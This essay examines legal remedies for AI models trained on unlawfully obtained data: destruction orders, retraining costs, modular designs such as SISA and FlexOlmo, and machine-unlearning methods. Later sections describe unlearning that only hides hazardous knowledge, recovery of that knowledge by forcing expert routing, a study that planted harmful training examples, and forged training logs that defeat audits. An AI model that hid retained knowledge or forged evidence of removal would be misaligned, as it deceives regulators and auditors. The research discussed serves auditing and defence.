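If a model contains unlawful copies, as the Munich judges held, a German claimant could ask for its destruction. The court would then have to decide whether destruction is proportionate, considering the interests of third parties such as hospitals and schools that use the model. In the London court's view, a model that stores none of the claimant's work isn't an infringing copy. It probably isn't equipment either, because nobody designed Stable Diffusion to copy one particular photograph.

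A developer could also avoid having to destroy its model by removing the copied text, even if the model kept the skill it had learned from that text. Copyright courts are better equipped to address the gain from that skill through damages.

### The European Data Protection Board's opinion

Data protection regulators face a similar question about whether a model contains information about people. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a company needs a legal basis, such as consent, to use personal data. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, published guidance for models built without a legal basis. The guidance, *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), answered a request from the Irish regulator.

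The effect of the original breach depends on whether the finished model is anonymous. The EDPB says that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's weights even if the developer never meant the model to reveal them. A model counts as anonymous only if both the chance of extracting someone's data directly from the weights and the chance of obtaining them by querying the model are insignificant. A regulator must consider every method that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

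This test is demanding because it applies to every person in the training data. If a developer trained on the records of 10 million people and protected 99.999% of them, someone could still extract the records of 100 people. A model might pass as an internal tool for a few employees but fail if its developer published the weights, because anyone could then attack them directly. Showing that a model resists known attacks doesn't prove that it would resist others.

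The EDPB then considers three situations in which a developer used personal data without a legal basis:

| Who uses the finished model | Does it contain personal data? | Effect of the original breach on later use |
|---|---|---|
| The company that broke the law | Yes | Depends on the case, and may make later use unlawful |
| A different company | Yes | Depends on the case, including whether the company checked the model's origin |
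| Either | No | None under the GDPR |

Whether the company that broke the law can keep using the model depends largely on its legal basis for doing so. Many companies rely on "legitimate interest", which requires that the interest be lawful, that the data be necessary to pursue it, and that people's rights not override it. The regulator should count the original breach against the company when weighing its interest against those rights, since people may not have expected anyone to use their data this way.

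A company that uses another developer's model must make an appropriate assessment of whether the developer trained it unlawfully. It should ask where the training data came from, including whether they came from a data breach. It can hardly claim not to know about a violation that a court or regulator has already found. The assessment should be more thorough if the company's use of the model poses greater risks to the people in the training data. The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to declare that they complied with privacy law, but this declaration is not conclusive.

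An attenuation rule would require similar checks of a small firm building on someone else's open model. But the EDPB doesn't require the later model to be remote from the original wrong, so a company can use an exact copy of the tainted model if it has its own legal basis and has made proper checks.

### When the model is anonymous

The EDPB's treatment of anonymous models is closer to attenuation, because the breach stops affecting later use once no personal data remain. It also lets developers keep what they gained from the breach. For example, a company could train a diagnostic model on stolen patient records, using methods that prevent anyone from recovering a patient's details. The model might diagnose cancer better because of the theft, yet the company could keep selling it under the GDPR.

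The regulator can still act against the company's original use of the records, and GDPR fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It is less clear whether the regulator could order the company to erase the anonymous model. The EDPB lists erasing a model among the remedies for unlawful training and applies that list here too, but it also says the breach should not affect the model's later operation, a contradiction that a fine would avoid.

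Italy has a stricter rule, mentioned in an EDPB footnote, that bars anyone from using data processed in violation of privacy law. The Italian rule resembles Holmes's rule in *Silverthorne*, but it applies to data, so a developer could argue that it doesn't cover an anonymous model.

### When a regulator can order erasure

The EDPB describes a range of measures, including a fine, a temporary limit on using the data, and erasure of the unlawful part of a dataset. If that isn't possible, a regulator may order the developer to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both. It must consider whether this would be proportionate, taking into account:

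- the risks to the people whose data the developer used
- the seriousness of the violation
- whether the measure is technically and financially feasible
- the amount of personal data involved

The regulator may also consider whether the developer could fix the problem another way, and the EDPB gives retraining as an example. This is a considerable improvement on the FTC's "in whole or in part" wording, because a regulator has to explain why destruction suits the case. But the EDPB doesn't say how to weigh the factors, so regulators in two countries could reach different decisions about the same model. Counting financial feasibility may also favor developers that have spent the most on their models.

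The EDPB's discussion covers only developers that had no legal basis for using the data. It does not resolve how later models are affected when a company had a legal basis but failed to tell people what it was doing.

### The CRIF and AZ Direct proceedings

Austria tried a stricter approach in a case about credit scores rather than AI, but its courts later moved away from it. MediaLaws' *Tainted Training Data and AI* describes the case. AZ Direct, an address publisher, was allowed to share people's names, addresses and dates of birth only for advertising. It passed them to CRIF, a credit reference agency, which used them to calculate and sell credit scores. The people hadn't consented and didn't know.

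After a complaint brought with the privacy group noyb, the Austrian regulator decided in March 2023 that CRIF had broken the law. It reasoned that because AZ Direct had transferred the data unlawfully, everything CRIF did with it was unlawful too. Under this "cascade" rule, CRIF couldn't have used the data lawfully even with its own legal basis.

The Federal Administrative Court agreed that both companies had broken the law. AZ Direct had shared the data for a purpose that wasn't allowed, and CRIF had no legal basis for using the data. The court judged each company's conduct separately and did not attribute AZ Direct's violation to CRIF.

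MediaLaws infers that a later company could sometimes use improperly obtained data lawfully. The inference is reasonable, but the court didn't have to decide the point because CRIF lost anyway. On this reading, a company with its own legal basis might keep the same data that someone else had shared unlawfully. That differs from the independent source exception, which required the police in *Murray* to obtain the bales again lawfully.

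Germany's federal data protection commissioner took a similar case-by-case position in December 2025 guidance for public authorities, according to MediaLaws. This approach protects careful companies from other people's mistakes but makes it harder for them to know in advance whether they can use a model.

### Regulators that have ordered destruction

Regulators can avoid having to decide whether a model should be destroyed or retrained if they act before training begins. In November 2024, the Italian regulator formally warned the publisher GEDI about its agreement to share data with OpenAI. MediaLaws reports that GEDI seemed unable to guarantee a proper legal basis for the sensitive data involved.

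In 2021, Australia's privacy regulator ordered Clearview AI, which had collected billions of photographs from the internet for a face recognition service, to destroy its images of people in Australia and the vectors, or lists of numbers describing each face, that it had calculated from them. The order didn't require Clearview to destroy the model that produced the vectors. Removing vectors is much easier than removing training data from a model, because a company can delete one person's vector without changing anyone else's. In 2024 the regulator decided not to take further action against Clearview, but the order remained in place.

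In January 2025, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission ordered Alipay to destroy a model built with data that the payment company Kakao Pay had sent it without proper consent. The data covered about 40 million users, including people who didn't use Apple's services. The model scored how likely customers were to have enough money for purchases from Apple. Apple wanted the scores to help it decide when to combine several small payments. The Commission also fined Kakao Pay about 6 billion won, then worth roughly $4 million. It is unclear how the Commission checked whether Alipay complied.

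Destruction was easier to justify here than it would be for a general chatbot. The model had one purpose, and Alipay had built it from data that Kakao Pay had no right to send. Destroying it removed Alipay's gain from that data without taking much that Alipay had obtained lawfully. The EDPB's factors would probably support the same order, because many people were affected and a scoring model is cheap to replace.

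## Retraining, and designs that make data removable

Alipay could probably rebuild its scoring model cheaply, but replacing a leading language model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Before ordering a replacement, a court should know what retraining involves and whether the developer could have built the model so that less of it needed retraining.

### Why retraining is the standard

When a developer retrains a model from scratch without the tainted data, the data don't affect the new weights, so nobody has to work out how they affected the old ones. *SoK* (2026), a survey of methods for removing the influence of training data from models, treats retraining as the main form of exact unlearning.

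*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) provides the usual definition of successful removal. Training involves chance, so the same data can produce different models. Removal succeeds if each possible model is exactly as likely as it would have been had the developer never used the removed data. Retraining without that data meets this definition automatically, which is why Bourtoule and colleagues say it gives the data owner a "certificate". Researchers judge approximate methods by how closely they match the probabilities that retraining would produce.

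The weights alone can't prove that a model was retrained without the disputed data, because runs on different data could in principle end with the same weights. The certificate therefore depends on the training procedure, and a court that orders retraining has to check the log of the run and the new list of training data, including for duplicates of the disputed material.

### What retraining costs

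Engineers estimate the computing needed to train a language model with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the model's weights. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per weight (a multiplication and an addition), and calculating how to adjust that weight during training takes about four more.

For example, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research organisation, trained a model with 7 billion weights on 1 trillion tokens:

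6 × 7 billion × 1 trillion = 4.2 × 10²² operations

According to *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025), this took 512 Nvidia H100 chips three days, or 36,864 chip-hours. The chips must have run at about 32% of their maximum speed, which is normal for this kind of training. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives a rental price of $2.82 per chip-hour, so repeating the run would cost about $104,000. It would cost about $130,000 at $3.53 per chip-hour, the typical advertised price in mid-October according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

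*Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), another survey, calls retraining "computationally infeasible in most cases". That is too strong for a model of this size, which costs $104,000 to retrain, less than many engineers earn in a year. But a model with ten times as many weights, trained on ten times as many tokens, needs a hundred times as much computing, which would cost about $10 million at the same rate.

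The leading models cost much more to train. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on the final training runs of the models it released. A chart in Poleg's *The price of the frontier* shows that the cost of the most expensive single run has grown roughly tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023, to hundreds of millions of dollars.

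The $500 million was only about a tenth of what OpenAI spent on computing for research and development that year. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models it never released. The share was also small at two Chinese developers, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. Retraining normally repeats only the final run, because the developer already knows which settings work. A developer that tells a judge it would lose a $5 billion investment may be counting experiments it wouldn't have to repeat. But if the court wants a separate team to choose the settings again, the developer would have to pay for some of those experiments again.

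The formula also leaves out the later stages of training. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it on example conversations. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and the training software rewards the better ones. These stages adjusted the old weights, so the developer has to repeat them on the new ones. Reinforcement learning costs more per operation than ordinary training because chips run less efficiently while the model is writing answers. Denain and Wu assume chips reach 5% to 20% of their maximum speed in reinforcement learning, compared with 15% to 35% in ordinary training. At 10% instead of 30%, the same number of operations costs three times as much.

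After retraining, the developer has to test the new model for safety, and its customers may have to adjust their systems. Achille and colleagues warn that a retrained model is generally not compatible with software built around the old one. For example, a hospital that refers patients to a specialist when a model's risk score exceeds 0.8 would need to check whether 0.8 still indicates the same level of risk. All this takes time as well as money. OpenAI told the Munich court that training a new model takes six months.

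Retraining can be much cheaper if the tainted data was added late in training. Suppose a developer trained on 4 trillion tokens of lawful text, then on 50 billion tokens that included a stolen database. If it saved a copy of the model (a checkpoint) just before the second phase, it needs to repeat only about 1.2% of the main training. The extra cost is also low if the developer was about to train a replacement anyway and can leave the tainted data out, provided the replacement doesn't start from the old weights and isn't trained on the old model's outputs.

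### Planning for removal before training

A developer can make later removal cheaper by preparing for it. In 2023, Achille and colleagues sorted the available methods by when the developer has to act and how certain the result is:

| When the developer acts | Certain removal | Probable removal |
|---|---|---|
| After training ("reactive") | Retraining | Unlearning |
| Before training, so that it can remove data later ("proactive") | Compartmentalisation | None listed |
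| Before training, so that it has nothing to remove ("preemptive") | Dataset emulation | Differential privacy |

Compartmentalisation keeps different data in separate parts of the model. Differential privacy adds noise during training to limit how much any small part of the data can affect the result. Differential privacy suits a complaint about one person's records better than a complaint about a pirated library, which may be a large part of the data. Bourtoule and colleagues also point out that this effect can't be limited to zero, because a model can't learn from data that has no effect on it.

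Dataset emulation replaces the original data with synthetic data generated by a first model. In a test by Achille and colleagues, a model trained on synthetic pictures of flowers identified 52% of flowers correctly, compared with 96% for one trained on the real pictures. Classing this method as certain removal overstates what it does, because the model that made the pictures had learned from the originals. Under Mukherjee and Chang's proposal for distilled models, a court might therefore presume that the second model was tainted too.

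### SISA and the problem of scattered data

The best-known form of compartmentalisation is SISA, short for "sharded, isolated, sliced, aggregated", which Bourtoule and colleagues introduced in 2019. It works as follows:

1. The developer splits the training data at random into *S* parts, called shards.
2. It trains a separate sub-model on each shard and passes nothing between them.
3. Within each shard, it adds the data in slices and saves a checkpoint before each new slice.
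4. When a user asks a question, the sub-models vote on the answer or the software averages their predictions.

To remove one record, the developer finds its shard and retrains that shard's sub-model from the last checkpoint before the record's slice. With 20 shards, the developer retrains at most a twentieth of the system. On average, slicing saves up to a third of that work.

The saving shrinks quickly if the developer has to remove many records. A randomly placed record misses a given shard with probability 1 − 1/*S*, so *k* records all miss it with probability (1 − 1/*S*)^*k*. The average number of shards that contain at least one of them is therefore

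*S* × (1 − (1 − 1/*S*)^*k*)

With 20 shards, this gives:

| Tainted items | Shards to retrain, on average | Share of the system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 8 | 40% |
| 60 | 19 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 100% |

Bourtoule and colleagues likewise found in their experiments that the time savings disappeared once the number of removals exceeded about three times the number of shards. Removing a single novel can cause this problem, because if the software cuts it into 60 pieces and scatters them across 20 shards, about 19 of the 20 sub-models need retraining.

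More shards wouldn't help with mass piracy. The Anthropic settlement covered 482,460 books. If a developer scattered that many over 10,000 shards, each shard would get about 48, and almost certainly none would be free of pirated books.

Small shards also produce weak sub-models. With 20 shards, Bourtoule and colleagues handled eight removal requests on a simple dataset of shopping records 4.63 times faster than full retraining, and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories, 39 requests went only 1.36 times faster, and the correct category was among the system's top five guesses about 19 percentage points less often. Starting every sub-model from one already trained on other images reduced the accuracy loss considerably, but this only helps if the starting model was not itself trained on improperly obtained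 data. Most SISA systems also have to run every sub-model for every question.

*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) explains that SISA's exact guarantee also assumes that people decide whether to request removal without looking at the model's behaviour. Authors often sue because a chatbot recited their books, which breaks this assumption. That probably matters little to a court, since the untouched sub-models still never processed the deleted book, but a developer shouldn't describe the result as mathematically exact without mentioning the assumption.

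Grouping data by source would avoid most of the scattering. If a developer put everything from one pirate site in a single shard, it could drop the sub-model trained on that shard and keep the rest. Achille and colleagues note that dropping a whole shard takes almost no computation, but warn that a sub-model trained on one kind of data may be too narrow to work well with the other sub-models.

### FlexOlmo and other modular models

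FlexOlmo deals with this problem by training each part of the model to work with a common base. It is a mixture-of-experts model. At many points in such a model, a component called a router sends each token to a few of several alternative blocks of weights, called experts. Developers normally train all the experts together. Shi and colleagues trained them separately:

1. They trained the 7-billion-weight model described above on general web text, excluding news and creative writing.
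2. For each of seven other collections, they copied part of this model and trained the copy on 50 billion tokens from that collection, keeping the original weights frozen. The collections were news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit posts.
3. They joined the seven new experts to the original one. The combined model had 37 billion weights and used about 20 billion for each token.

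To remove one owner's data, a developer deletes that owner's expert and the corresponding row of the router. No retraining is necessary, because the other experts were never trained on that data.

Shi and colleagues tested this by removing the news expert. The model became worse at writing news stories, but its performance on unrelated tasks hardly changed. This is encouraging, though news was probably an easy case, as their scores out of 100 suggest:

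| Test | Original public model alone | Complete FlexOlmo |
|---|---|---|
| News writing | 76.0 | 80.7 |
| Poetry | 47.8 | 62.2 |
| Mathematics | 8.2 | 48.5 |
| Programming | 1.1 | 17.2 |
| Average of all tests | 42.4 | 52.4 |

The public model could already write news fairly well, so removing the news expert could do little harm. Removing the mathematics expert would probably hurt performance much more, since no other expert scored above 16 in mathematics on its own. But if the mathematics data were stolen, the drop in performance would also be a reasonable measure of what the developer gained from them.

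In a smaller experiment with four collections, FlexOlmo kept the data separate and still scored higher than a conventional mixture-of-experts model trained with the same amount of computation, averaging 47.8 against 46.3. The conventional model scored 51.5 when it used all the same data and twice the computation. However, a later version of FlexOlmo with three experts needed 2.5 times as much computation to produce an answer as an ordinary 7-billion-weight model.

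The guarantee also has limits. If some of the stolen text is in the public data, every expert inherits it. Shi and colleagues also tuned the router with all the experts in place, using public texts chosen to resemble each owner's data. A strict court might require the developer to repeat the tuning after removing an expert. Skipping the tuning altogether lowered the average score only from 52.4 to 51.3.

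A developer can't get the same result just by using a mixture-of-experts design. *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) points out that the knowledge a developer wants to remove may be spread over several experts. *GRIP* (2026) reports that some unlearning methods only change the routing so the model avoids the experts that hold the knowledge. Someone with access to the weights can force the model to use those experts and recover the knowledge.

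Other researchers train ordinary mixture-of-experts models so that modules form during training. *EMO* (2026) describes one with 14 billion weights and 128 experts, trained on a trillion tokens. One of its experts processes every token, so text from every owner affects that expert. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) moves hazardous knowledge into experts that a developer can remove before releasing the model. Removing them barely changed the model's general ability, but the researchers still added a light round of unlearning, which suggests that some of the knowledge remained in other parts of the model. These designs may help control what a model can do, but FlexOlmo's separation by owner offers much stronger proof that data a developer had no right to use has been removed.

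### What else has to go

Retraining the main model achieves little if the developer keeps other things that carry the same data. A removal order should also cover:

- checkpoints saved after the tainted data entered, including backups
- models that started from the tainted weights, or that the developer merged with them
- models distilled from the tainted model
- synthetic data that the tainted model wrote, and labels or scores it gave to other data

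The developer should keep checkpoints saved before training on the tainted data began, because they reduce the compute needed for exact removal. It may also be able to keep distilled models that pass the tests for remoteness from the original wrong. But rebuilding a later model from synthetic data generated by the tainted model would repeat the problem.

Synthetic data are easy to overlook because they often sit in a general-purpose folder with no record of which model wrote them. A developer that can't tell synthetic data from human writing may have to discard the whole folder. Labeling synthetic data with the model's name and version would avoid this.

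### Who should bear the cost of poor preparation

Nearly all the efficient ways to remove data depend on decisions the developer makes before training. *Unlearning in LLMs* notes that sharding and checkpointing are impractical once a model is trained and in use. When a developer says that removal is infeasible, its own earlier choices may therefore be the reason.

This makes it dangerous to excuse infeasible deletion, as Ring's FTC order does. Suppose that keeping data separate costs a developer $3 million and would let it remove a disputed source for $2 million. Without separation, it would have to retrain for $100 million. If there is a one-in-ten chance of a removal order, its expected costs are:

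| Legal rule | Developer keeps data separate | Developer mixes everything |
|---|---|---|
| It must remove the data whatever the cost | $3.2 million | $10 million |
| It need not remove data if removal is infeasible | $3.2 million | $0 |

The first rule gives developers a reason to keep their data separate. The second lets them save money by mixing it together, and only developers that kept their data separate ever have to remove any of it.

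Courts should instead ask what the developer could reasonably have done before training. The answer depends on the date and the size of the model, since FlexOlmo appeared only in 2025 and nobody has shown that it works at the size of the largest models. But developers have long been able to record their sources and save checkpoints. A checkpoint of a 7-billion-weight model, with everything needed to resume training, takes up roughly 100 gigabytes, so fifty would fit on one large hard drive.

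Courts also shouldn't treat separation as an admission that the developer knew the data were unlawful. A developer that puts a doubtful dataset in a separate module may simply be cautious, and if claimants could use that caution against it, its lawyers would advise it to mix all its data together. Separation shouldn't excuse deliberate piracy either. Courts can use other evidence, such as messages about downloading from a pirate site, to decide whether the piracy was deliberate.

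Sometimes retraining will still be out of proportion to the wrong, even if the developer is to blame for the expense. A court could then let the developer keep the model but make it pay enough to remove the advantage of not having kept its data separate. Under the formula used above for deterring piracy, the payment in the example would be at least $32 million ($3.2 million ÷ 0.1), about a third of the cost of retraining.

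## Unlearning methods and how far their results can be proved

A developer facing an order to retrain will often propose approximate unlearning instead, which means adjusting the finished model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on the disputed data. This is attractive partly because it is quick, whereas retraining a large model can take months. California gives businesses 45 days to answer a request to delete personal data, or 90 with an extension, according to *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024). Before accepting the proposal, a court should find out what the method removes and whether anyone can check the result.

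### How the methods work

The developer usually goes through four steps:

1. It collects the material it has to remove, such as the text of some pirated novels. Researchers call this the forget set.
2. It collects a retain set, which in practice is a sample of the lawful material whose effects it wants to keep.
3. It picks an objective, a formula whose value the software tries to make as small as possible.
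4. The software changes the weights a little at a time until the model does badly on the forget set, and stops before the model gets much worse at everything else.

The simplest objective is

error on the retain set − λ × error on the forget set

where λ sets how much forgetting counts. Because of the minus sign, the software improves its score by making the model worse at predicting the novels. Engineers call this gradient ascent, since it runs ordinary training backwards on the forget set.

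Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point because the error it increases has no upper limit. The error on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives that token, so it rises from 0.1 at a probability of 90% to 6.9 at 0.1% and 13.8 at one in a million. Training can therefore keep increasing the error long after the novels are gone, by ruining the model's command of English.

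Preference-based methods add a brake. They adapt a technique that developers use to teach chatbots which answers people prefer. In negative preference optimisation, or NPO, the software treats the forget set as a collection of rejected answers. It compares a text's current probability, *p*, with its probability in the original model, *p*₀, and multiplies each backward step by

2*p*^β / (*p*^β + *p*₀^β)

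With β set to 1, this factor starts at 1. It falls to 0.18 when the text is a tenth as probable as it was at the start, and to 0.02 at a hundredth, so the weights nearly stop changing. A simpler related method trains the model to answer "I don't know" rather than give the correct answer.

Other methods change the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between a question and its answer. One of them, RMU, pushes the activations for forget-set text in a random direction and keeps those for retain-set text where they were. On forget-set text, the later parts of the model then receive noise and can't give a useful answer.

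A developer can also use distillation for unlearning. The developer first suppresses the content in the old model (the teacher), then trains a new model (the student) from random starting weights on the teacher's answers about permitted subjects. The student inherits no weights, so content that is hidden but still stored in the teacher can't be copied across directly. However, the students that Borkar and colleagues tested picked up little of their teacher's memorised text but often most of its advantage, so distillation seems much better at removing memorised text than at removing the benefit of the data.

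### What counts as success

The formal goal is to come statistically close to a model retrained without the data. For any set of possible models *S*,

Pr(unlearned model is in *S*) ≤ e^ε × Pr(retrained model is in *S*) + δ

and the same must hold with the two models swapped. With ε at 0.1 and δ at zero, no result can be more than about 10.5% likelier after unlearning than after retraining.

Suppose an expert examines a model to decide whether its developer ever used the data, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm. Under a formula that Achille and colleagues give for differential privacy, the expert's chance of catching a model that did use the data is at most e^ε × 5% + δ. When ε is 0.1, the limit is 5.5%, hardly better than guessing. When ε is 3, it is slightly over 100%, so the guarantee no longer limits the expert.

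Few methods come with such a guarantee. According to *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026), most existing proofs only work for simple models whose training error has a single low point, and only a handful cover the kind of training that large networks need. The researchers also built a test of these claims. In each run, a computer randomly chooses which of several batches of data to include, trains a model, and then unlearns those batches. An auditor who sees the unlearned model guesses which batches were included. If unlearning worked, the auditor should be right only about half the time. The more often the auditor is right, the larger ε must be.

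Methods with a mathematical guarantee did well, and the audit's lower bounds on their ε were very small. For popular methods without one, including gradient ascent, the lower bound was often above 50 or 60. Since e^50 is about 5 × 10²¹, an ε that large offers practically no protection. These results come from tests on a collection of small photographs and Shakespeare's text, not on a commercial chatbot. The audit also needs many complete rounds of training and unlearning, which would be too expensive for a leading model. It can disprove a guarantee but can't prove one, because bad guesses by the auditor may mean either that the method is good or that the auditor is poor at guessing.

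### What tests on language models have found

Two sets of tests from 2024, TOFU and MUSE, shaped the field. TOFU trains a model on facts about invented authors and then removes some of those facts. Because the authors don't exist, researchers can easily train a comparison model on data that never mentions them. MUSE applies six criteria, including whether the model still reproduces the removed text, can still state facts from it, or still reveals that the text was in the training data. A model can fail the last criterion by forgetting too much. If it predicts a removed novel worse than one it wasn't trained on, an observer can tell that the first was removed.

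Both tests include a retrained model for comparison, but later researchers using TOFU often left it out and only counted wrong answers. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, object that more wrong answers aren't always better. Suppose a model retrained without a novel answers 12% of questions about it correctly because the training data still includes reviews. An unlearned model that scores zero has learned to withhold answers about the novel, so it behaves differently from a model that was never trained on it.

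Most studies also test an easier task than a court would set. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) explains that researchers typically add data by fine-tuning a finished model and then remove the same data. A pirated novel usually enters a model during the main training run, mixed with reviews, quotations and fan sites, so success in tests on invented authors is weak evidence that a method would work on the novel.

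More recent tests have been harsher. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Pal, 2025) compared twelve methods and found that multiple-choice questions often overstate success, because they don't show what the model writes when it answers freely. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) looked at side effects. It used five methods, including NPO and RMU, to suppress hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity in two open models, then asked the models harmless expert questions from neighbouring areas. The table gives the share of biology questions answered correctly, with the range across the five methods.

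| Questions | Llama 3 8B before | After | Zephyr 7B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 69% | 25–33% | 66% | 25–46% |
| General knowledge | 60% | 37–54% | 59% | 42–58% |
| Harmless, but close to the hazardous topics | 100% | 26–48% | 98% | 26–67% |

A developer could easily miss this damage. After RMU, Zephyr's general knowledge score fell by only about one point, while its score on the harmless neighbouring questions fell from 98% to 47%. An AI model wrote these questions, just 100 per subject, and a human expert checked only the cybersecurity ones. Still, a few bad questions are unlikely to explain drops this large.

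Court-ordered unlearning can therefore remove too much. If a hospital software company has to make its model unlearn a stolen set of heart scans, the model may also get worse at reading the heart scans the company licensed. A remedy meant to remove only the wrongful gain would then destroy lawful value as well, and the model's general test scores might not reveal the loss.

Unlearning can also remove too little. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that methods that work in English may leave the same knowledge available in other languages. Knowledge that seemed to be gone has also come back after a small amount of further training, even on harmless material, or after developers compressed the model to make it cheaper to run. Yoon and colleagues cite several such findings as evidence that many methods hide knowledge instead of removing it. When Diamant and colleagues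 tried to recover what they had suppressed, some methods lost most of their apparent success. RMU held up well on Llama, but it also damaged that model's answers to the harmless questions more than any other method did.

In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) urge caution about these recoveries. Some tests put a lot of new information into the model, so testers may be reteaching the subject rather than uncovering what the model had kept. An expert could check by giving the same brief training to the unlearned model and to a control model that never had the data. If the unlearned model picks up the material much faster, some of it was probably still there.

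*Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the ranking of unlearning methods on privacy changes with the data, the model and the attack used in the test. A developer that picks its own test can probably find one that its method passes.

### Three things a court may want

A court that orders unlearning may want the model to stop producing the content, stop containing it, or stop benefiting from it, and these aims need different methods.

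| Method | Does the model stop producing the content? | Does it stop containing it? | Does it stop benefiting from it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter | Mostly, if the developer runs the model itself | No | No |
| Refusal training, gradient ascent or NPO | Often, in ordinary use | Not reliably | Not reliably |
| Changing the activations | Often | Not reliably | Partly, with damage to lawful knowledge nearby |
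| Distillation into a fresh model | Probably, for exact passages | Largely, for exact passages | Mostly not |
| Unlearning with a proven guarantee | Only as far as retraining would | Yes, within the limits set by ε and δ | Yes, within the same limits |
| Retraining | Not necessarily | Yes, except for what other data supply | Yes, in the new model |

Bogen and colleagues, a group of more than thirty computer scientists and lawyers, distinguish removing data from suppressing outputs, and point out that most methods for generative AI only suppress outputs. A filter may even need the content it is meant to block, since software can't recognise pictures of Spiderman without learning what Spiderman looks like. Filters are also little use for open models, because anyone who downloads the weights can run them without the filter.

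Removal doesn't guarantee suppression either, which is why the table's entry for retraining is "not necessarily". Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. It can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse because those pictures included people's holiday photographs from Disney World. Similarly, a model retrained without one patient's records could guess the patient's illness from the records of similar people and a few details in the question.

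The benefit a model gains from the data is the hardest thing to remove. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer that trains a model on another company's worked solutions to mathematical problems, without permission, and later has to make the model unlearn them. The model could refuse every problem in the set and still be much better at mathematics than it would have been without the solutions. If a model retrained without them would lack that skill, a properly unlearned model has to lose it too.

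Some evidence suggests that current methods don't achieve this. Yoon and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which researchers added harmful examples to the training data to change a model's general behaviour, then tried to make the model unlearn exactly those examples. The methods often failed to undo the change. A skill gained from pirated books is also a general change in behaviour, though it may be spread more widely than an effect planted by researchers.

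Standard tests of unlearning score a method higher if the model stays as capable as before. But a court that wants to remove a wrongful gain needs the model to become less capable wherever the improperly obtained data had helped it. So if a developer reports that unlearning left performance unchanged, either the data added very little or the developer has kept the benefit.

What unlearning needs to achieve depends on the wrong it is meant to remedy. In 2019 the European Union's highest court required Google to hide certain search results about people from users in the EU, without necessarily deleting the underlying data. Stopping the output was enough because the harm came from people finding the information. The Munich court required the song lyrics to be removed from ChatGPT's answers and from any model stored in Germany. Disgorgement is meant to take away the benefit a developer gained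 from the data, which filtering a model's output does not do.

Bogen and colleagues think suppression is often what the parties care about. They recommend that judges ask whether the developer made reasonable best efforts rather than expect perfect results. Yoon and colleagues build on their work but would reserve the word "unlearning" for methods that match a model retrained without the data, so that nobody confuses a chatbot that withholds the data with one that no longer contains it. The two positions are compatible. Reasonable efforts at suppression suit a case where a chatbot recites a poem, but they would let a company that stole a dataset for its commercial value keep nearly all of that value.

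Matching a retrained model isn't a perfect goal either. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues) shows that, for some tasks, a system that aims at perfect retraining after each deletion can expose the data of people who never asked for deletion. This matters most for services that continually handle individual requests, and much less for a single order about a pirated library.

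### Why tests of outputs can't prove that the data are gone

An expert can't test a model on every possible question. Suppose the expert asks 10,000 questions and the model never outputs any of the disputed text. By a standard rule of thumb, the expert can be 95% confident that the true rate of such outputs is below 3 in 10,000. If users ask 10 million similar questions, there could still be up to 3,000 leaks. The estimate also applies only to questions like the ones the expert asked, and someone who wants the text will ask different ones.

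A retrained comparison model is useful evidence, but lawyers can misuse it. If a developer retrains without an author's novel and the new model produces a similar passage, Bogen and colleagues do not accept this as proof that the novel didn't cause the original output, because other copies or adaptations of the novel may remain in the training data. They are also wary of treating a different output as proof that the novel was the cause, since two models trained on identical data can answer the same question differently.

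Even full access to a model's weights doesn't settle whether the model was trained on a disputed record. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) showed that a developer can reach practically the same weights from different data. Each training step depends only on the average effect of a small batch of examples, and another batch can have almost the same average effect. A dishonest developer could therefore replace every batch in its training log that contained the disputed record with one that didn't, then present the log as proof that it never used the record. An auditor who reran the steps would get nearly the same weights, and would have to accept the small differences because the same computation can give slightly different results on different computers.

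In that case the developer could claim to have unlearned the record without changing the model. Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is a property of the procedure, not of the finished weights. An auditor can check only that the developer ran a particular algorithm designed for outside scrutiny.

Researchers have demonstrated forging training logs on standard models and datasets. Forging is probably easier when the developer is hiding the use of one person's record than of a pirated library, because the developer would have to find substitutes for only a few batches rather than a large part of the training run. However rarely anyone forges a log, two developers could hold identical weights even though only one of them used the stolen data.

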